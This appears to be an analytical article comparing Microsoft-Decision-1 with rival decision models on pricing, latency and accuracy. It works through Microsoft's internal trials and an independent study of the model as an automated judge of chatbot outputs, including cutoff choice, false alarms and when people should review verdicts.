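Microsoft reported a lead of 1.2 percentage points over Jev. If that lead held for these tickets and the help desk forwarded all of them without review, it would prevent 12,000 mistakes and save $60,000 a month, far more than any difference in price. If JevBench's ranking is a better guide to the help desk's tickets, the same calculation favors Jev.

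### What the rivals charge

Jev cost $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output, before Microsoft's model existed. For a short time it was free on Vercel, which gives developers access to many AI models through one service. Vercel's *Jev API, Pricing & Playground* lists 25 September as the end of that promotion.

OpenAI charges more for its Decisions API, at $0.10 per million input tokens with free output, according to IT之家's *基于GPT-6 Luna，OpenAI宣布全面开放决策API* (2026). GPT-6 Luna has the same input price on OpenAI's ordinary interface, so the only discount is the free output, which saves about 7% on a 15-token answer and 57% on a 250-token answer.

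| Service | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | 1,000 decisions of 950 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| djev (announced price, September) | $0.035 | Free | $0.033 |
| Jev (September) | $0.042 | Free | $0.040 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | $0.042 | Free | $0.040 |
| OpenAI Decisions API (October) | $0.10 | Free | $0.095 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 15 output tokens (September) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.103 |
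| GPT-6 Sol, 15 output tokens (September) | $2 | $10 | $2.05 |

The table uses 950 tokens for every model to make the prices comparable, so its cost for djev is higher than Benchmark Heaven's $0.026.

OpenAI's service can still be the cheapest for a developer who sends the same long context again and again. OpenAI charges only $0.01 per million tokens for input that it has stored from an earlier request, while Microsoft's price list for version 1.1 has no lower rate for repeated input. If c is the share of input that comes from storage, OpenAI's average price per million tokens is

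$0.10 − $0.09 × c

which falls below $0.042 when c is more than about 64%.

If each request contains a 3,000-token policy that stays the same and a 500-token ticket that changes, a thousand decisions after the first request would cost $0.08 with OpenAI and $0.147 with Microsoft. The OpenAI figure assumes that OpenAI can reuse the whole policy from its cache. Caching usually works only for text at the start of a request, so a policy placed after the ticket might not qualify.

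Foundry customers can choose between Microsoft-Decision-1 and OpenAI's service without leaving Microsoft's platform. Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) explains how to call OpenAI's service there, though its rollout began only in US regions.

Classifier.dev resells Jev's answers for a flat $20 a month, which covers up to 200,000 classifications a day. A customer who uses the full allowance pays $0.0033 per thousand, about one twelfth of Jev's own price for a 950-token decision. The subscription becomes cheaper than paying by the token at about 500,000 such decisions a month.

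### Running an open model instead

Developers can also run a decision model themselves, paying for hardware rather than tokens. H2O-Lightning-4B and d1-3B, a small model from Liquid AI, both have public weights.

Benchmark Heaven estimated in September what several open models would cost if a large provider ran them at its usual prices. Two models based on Qwen3.5-4B would cost about $0.022 per thousand decisions, roughly half of Jev's price. Bespoke Nimble 9B, which judging by its name has as many weights as Microsoft's model, would cost $0.105. The smallest models would cost less than a cent, but they made many more mistakes. Laya, at $0.0029, had an intelligence score of 63, compared with Jev's 90.

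These estimates assume that many customers share the hardware. A company that rents a chip for itself pays for every hour, whether or not requests arrive. Suppose a suitable chip costs $2 an hour, or $1,460 a month, and makes one decision every 29 milliseconds, H2O's local time. It could make about 91 million decisions a month:

| Decisions per month | Rented chip, per 1,000 decisions | Microsoft-Decision-1, per 1,000 decisions |
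|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.46 | $0.04 |
| 10 million | $0.146 | $0.04 |
| 37 million | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 91 million | $0.016 | $0.04 |

The rented chip is cheaper only if the company keeps it busy at least 40% of the time. The help desk with a million tickets would pay $1,460 instead of $40, before counting the engineers' time. Processing several requests together would lower the cost at high volumes, and a company that already owns a chip with spare capacity would pay much less. Most other companies would run a decision model themselves mainly for speed and control over their data.

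### Why do Microsoft and TypeSafe AI charge the same?

Microsoft probably copied Jev's price, although there is no direct evidence that it did. Jev's price had been public for more than three weeks when Microsoft released its model, and Smith notes that the two models compete directly at the same advertised input price. Because they also use the same request format, a developer who already uses Jev has little reason not to try Microsoft's model.

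Two companies with different models and servers are very unlikely to have both arrived at $0.042 from their costs. Microsoft also kept the same global price for version 1.1, which needs less than half as much arithmetic per token as the original. If the price closely followed computing costs, it would probably have changed.

Microsoft may still make money at this price. On a chip that sustains 500 trillion operations a second, a model with nine billion weights can process about 100 million tokens an hour, for which Microsoft would charge $4.20. If the chip costs $2 an hour, as in the example above, Microsoft would cover that cost by using it about half the time. This is a rough guess, since it leaves out staff and the other costs of running the service, and Microsoft's real hardware costs may be quite different.

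## Do the figures hold up in real work?

Microsoft-Decision-1 was between 3 and 100 times faster than a generative model in the workplace tests for which Microsoft has given speed figures. Its accuracy varied by task. It chose the correct tool for an agent about 96% of the time in one test, but was right only about three quarters of the time when judging the quality of AI responses in another. Nearly all of these figures come from people at Microsoft, and no outside customer appears to have published comparable ones.

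### Trials inside Microsoft

Researchers at Xbox used the model to sort more than 10,000 comments and reviews from surveys, the game store Steam and the social network X into a set of themes they had defined. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft found the quality competitive with GPT-6 Sol's. The sorting was more than 14 times faster and cost one two-hundredth as much.

If each request had 600 tokens, including the comment and the theme descriptions, sorting 10,000 comments would cost about 25 cents with Microsoft's model and $50 with GPT-6 Sol, 200 times as much. The saving hardly matters for a single study, but it would matter more if Xbox sorted every new comment as it arrived.

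The claim about quality is harder to assess because neither Pogorelec nor 鲍 gives an error rate for either model or says whether people labelled the comments with correct answers. If Xbox only checked how often the two models agreed, the result would be weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose GPT-6 Sol was right 90% of the time and Microsoft's model agreed with it on 90% of the comments. Microsoft's model could then have been right 80% to 100% of the time, depending on which model was wrong when they disagreed.

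The team behind Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had the model rate responses from chatbots and agents. Microsoft reported that the results were competitive with GPT-5.6 Luna's and that processing was 100 times faster. If Microsoft's model took 85 milliseconds per response, Luna would have taken 8.5 seconds, which is slow for one of OpenAI's smaller models. Luna may have been reasoning at length, or the team may have timed whole batches rather than single requests. The accounts of this trial also give no error rates.

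Microsoft also tried the model in Microsoft Discovery, its platform for scientific research, where AI agents evaluate experiments and revise their plans. Pogorelec reports that the model's scores were 46 times more consistent than a generative model's, and that the scoring ran three times faster. Consistent scores can still be wrong, and it is unclear how Microsoft measured consistency. If it compared variances, the typical spread of the scores was about seven times smaller (√46).

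The whole replanning process in Discovery ran nearly four times faster. Faster scoring can't explain all of that, because tripling its speed would have made the process at most three times faster, even if the process had consisted entirely of scoring. Perhaps the steadier scores led the agents to revise their plans less often, or Microsoft changed something else at the same time.

Microsoft said that in tests on service incidents, the model found relevant information better and faster than a generative model, but Pogorelec's account includes no numbers. *Bing Search & Copilot Experimenting With Microsoft-Decision-1* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post by Rangan Majumder: "We're experimenting with it in Copilot and it's pretty good!" Asked about Bing, Krishna Madhavan replied only that "we are always experimenting!"

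### Choosing a tool for an agent

A Microsoft employee used decision models to pick the right Work IQ tool before anything ran, and the experiment has exact scores. Work IQ gives AI agents access to a person's mail, meetings, chats and files through several tools, some much slower than others. Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* explains that the "fetch" and "ask" tools can both answer "Who is my manager?", but "fetch" reads a known record in about a second, while "ask" hands the question to Copilot and takes 22 to 34 seconds.

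Jev answered 131 of 134 questions correctly, while Microsoft-Decision-1 and OpenAI's Decisions API each answered 128 correctly. On a second set of 102 questions, Microsoft's model got 92 right and Jev got 91. These differences are too small to rank the models. Even if Jev and Microsoft's model disagreed on only three of the 134 questions, and Jev was right each time, two equally accurate models would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time by chance.

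When Jev chose the tool in the employee's app, the median answer took 5.6 seconds, compared with 22.3 seconds for "ask" alone. The time saved comes from avoiding the slow tool, and Microsoft's model should save about as much because it makes nearly the same choices. Its own speed hardly matters here, since the difference between an 85-millisecond decision and the 459 milliseconds JevBench measured from Germany is less than 7% of a 5.6-second answer.

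### Judging other models' work

Kim and Qardahji published the most detailed test on 18 November. Companies that build chatbots and agents often use a second AI model to check the output, for example to see whether an agent followed a policy or completed its task. Kim and Qardahji had Microsoft-Decision-1 and 12 generative models, which they call chat judges, do such checks. All 13 models used the same evaluators, the programs that send the model a question and turn its answer into a score or a pass/fail verdict. The checks already had labels, so Kim and Qardahji could count how many verdicts were right.

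| | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Chat judges |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per call | 0.59 s | 2.14 to 8.97 s |
| Cost per 1,000 calls | $0.12 | $0.70 to $34.39 |
| Output tokens per call | about 2 | 170 to 440 |
| Verdicts that changed on a rerun | 1.8% | 3.5% to 5.0% (three older models) |

The times come from 60 checks of coherence and task completion, which every judge received one at a time. Kim and Qardahji estimated the costs from list prices and the tokens each call used, without any discount for repeated input.

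A team that runs 20 checks on each of 1,000 test conversations whenever it changes its agent would make 20,000 calls per change. Those calls would cost $2.40 with Microsoft's model and between $14 and $688 with the chat judges. They would take 3.3 hours with Microsoft's model and between 12 and 50 hours with the others if the team ran them one after another. The team could shorten all of these times by sending many calls at once.

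### Why the advantage is not 35 times here

The chat judges took 2.14 to 8.97 seconds, or 3.6 to 15 times as long as Microsoft's model. That is well short of the 35 times that Microsoft claimed against GPT-6 Sol. The launch claim implies about 3 seconds for GPT-6 Sol, which is within the judges' range, so unusually fast judges don't explain the smaller gap.

The multiple is smaller because Microsoft's model took 0.59 seconds, about seven times the 85 milliseconds Microsoft reported at launch. If it had answered in 85 milliseconds, the chat judges would have taken 25 to 106 times as long.

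Longer inputs explain some of the extra half second. Each call had roughly 2,900 input tokens, and processing them would take about 104 milliseconds on a chip that sustains 500 trillion operations a second, compared with 34 for an average JevBench decision. Most of the remaining 435 milliseconds or so presumably came from the network and the service around the model. The same kind of delay reduces the speed multiple for a caller in Germany.

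Xbox's figure of 14 times falls within the same range, but the Copilot team's 100 times is far above it. Kim and Qardahji mention that other Microsoft posts report larger speedups on other tasks. They advise treating their own ratios as rough because each judge ran on a separate deployment.

### A stricter judge is not a more accurate one

For each pass/fail check, the model gives a probability that the response passes. The evaluator fails any response whose probability is below a cutoff, which is 0.75 by default. Raising the cutoff catches more bad responses but also rejects more good ones.

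Here is what the study's rates would mean for 100 good responses and 100 bad ones:

| Judge | Bad responses caught | Good responses passed | Right verdicts, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1, cutoff 0.75 | 78 | 70 | 148 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, cutoff 0.5 | 69 | 79 | 148 |
| Four OpenAI chat judges | 75 to 78 | 78 to 80 | 153 to 158 |

Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 catches nine more bad responses but wrongly rejects nine more good ones, so the model is right 148 times either way. The higher cutoff suits a team for which missing a bad response is worse than rejecting a good one.

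The default cutoff of 0.75 also makes Microsoft's model look better than it should in one comparison. The model caught more failing responses than 10 of the 12 chat judges, but partly because the cutoff was strict enough to reject 30% of the good responses too.

The comparison is fairer at a cutoff where the judges pass about the same share of good responses. At a cutoff of 0.5, Microsoft's model passed about the same share as four OpenAI judges (GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and both the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6), but each of them caught six to nine more of every 100 bad responses. The Copilot team had found GPT-5.6 Luna roughly equal to Microsoft's model at a similar job. The team may have used easier responses, or it may have considered a gap of this size "competitive".

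The better chat judges can be worth their price. None of the 12 costs more than $34.39 per thousand calls, so 200 verdicts cost at most $6.88. Of those 200, at least five more will be right than with the cheaper judge, so each extra right verdict costs at most $1.38. If a wrong verdict costs the team more than that, for example because an engineer spends ten minutes looking for a fault that isn't there, the better judge is cheaper overall.

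These averages may not apply to a particular kind of check, because Kim and Qardahji found that results varied a lot between evaluators. Saha wants automated alerts to catch at least 80% of failures, and at least 80% of alarms to be real. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, Microsoft's model would miss both targets. At a threshold of 0.75, it would catch 78% of failures, and 72% of its alarms would be real. At 0.5, it would catch 69% of failures, and 77% of its alarms would be real.

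### False alarms when failures are rare

Most products produce fewer bad responses than good ones. If 50 of 1,000 responses are bad, the 0.75 cutoff catches 39 of them but also rejects 285 good ones, so only about one in eight rejected responses is actually bad. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 raises that to about one in seven, and the best rates among the four OpenAI judges would raise it only to about one in six.

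The problem can be much worse in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes generative judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. Only 0.6% of the judges' alarms were real. MagicSchool raised this to 49% by softening the criteria, choosing the judge model separately for each evaluator, and raising an alarm only when several runs of the same judge all found a failure. The judges still caught every case in a test set of especially serious failures.

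Requiring several runs to agree would help less with Microsoft's model, because if it wrongly rejects a good response once, it will probably do so again. When Kim and Qardahji ran 942 checks twice, the model changed its verdict on 17 of them. Three older chat judges changed theirs more often: GPT-4.1 mini 47 times, GPT-4.1 43 times and GPT-5.5 33 times. Kim and Qardahji didn't rerun the newer chat judges.

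Like rewording a question, running the checks a second time would expose few mistakes. Of the 200 verdicts, 148 were right. At that 26% error rate, about 245 of the verdicts on those 942 checks would be wrong, and the changed verdicts could have exposed at most 17 of them.

The verdicts change even though the model only computes scores and writes no text, probably because servers process different customers' requests together. This can alter the rounding in the calculations and move a score from just above the cutoff to just below it. The 1.8% is slightly higher than the 1.3% that Microsoft reported at launch for altered requests, though the two tests used different questions.

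### When should a person look?

A person could review the verdicts closest to the cutoff. Kim and Qardahji looked at 241 verdicts within 0.15 of the 0.75 cutoff, meaning the model gave the response a probability between 0.60 and 0.90 of passing. Only 51% of these verdicts were right, about as many as a coin toss would get, compared with 74% of the remaining verdicts.

A reviewer would therefore find about 49 mistakes in every 100 verdicts near the cutoff, compared with 26 in every 100 others. But most of the mistakes are among the others, because there are many more of them. The model's overall accuracy must be between 70% and 78%, its accuracy rates on good and bad responses. If all these figures cover the same checks, overall accuracy can reach 70% only if there were at least about 1,100 verdicts, even allowing for rounding. In that case, about 118 of the mistakes were near the cutoff and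 at least 220 were elsewhere, so reviewing the 241 verdicts closest to the cutoff would find at most about a third of the mistakes.

Whether that is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a review takes one minute and always gives the right answer:

| Cost of a mistake | Average loss per unreviewed verdict, near the cutoff | Average loss per unreviewed verdict, elsewhere | Cheapest plan |
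|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.49 min | 0.26 min | Review nothing |
| 3 minutes | 1.47 min | 0.78 min | Review only those near the cutoff |
| 10 minutes | 4.9 min | 2.6 min | Review everything |

Reviewing only the verdicts near the cutoff takes the least time overall when a mistake uses up about two to four times as much time as a review. If each mistake uses up ten minutes, the figure used for misrouted tickets, the team would do better to review every verdict or find a more accurate judge.

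Kim and Qardahji warn that the probability isn't the chance that the verdict is right. This is partly because of the 0.75 cutoff. The evaluator fails a response with a 0.70 probability of passing, even though the response is more likely good than bad according to the model. Even with perfect calibration, that verdict would be right only 30% of the time. If a perfectly calibrated model's scores were spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.90, 57.5% of its verdicts in that range would be right, not far above the 51% in the study. The low accuracy near the cutoff therefore doesn't prove bad calibration.

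Scores on rating questions can also hide the model's uncertainty. According to the PyTorchKR post on the release, each score is an average of the scale's levels, weighted by their probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 3, a score of 1.5 could mean that the probability is split evenly between levels 1 and 2, or between 0 and 3. A person should probably review the second case first, but a program can tell the two apart only by reading the probability of each level. Microsoft's documentation recommends using these scores to rank items and set thresholds, not as absolute grades.

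For pass/fail checks, Saha recommends setting the cutoff from examples that people have labelled. The usual cutoff of 0.50 can fail badly even when a model separates good and bad responses perfectly. For example, if the model gives every bad response a 0.40 probability of failure and every good one 0.10, a cutoff of 0.50 catches none of the bad responses, while 0.30 catches them all.

Saha's method splits the labelled examples into five parts, chooses the cutoff on four and measures the results on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. This avoids overrating a cutoff that happens to suit a few examples. A team can use the same examples to decide which verdicts people should review. It can group the verdicts by probability, count the mistakes in each group, and send a group to a person if its mistakes cost more than the reviews.
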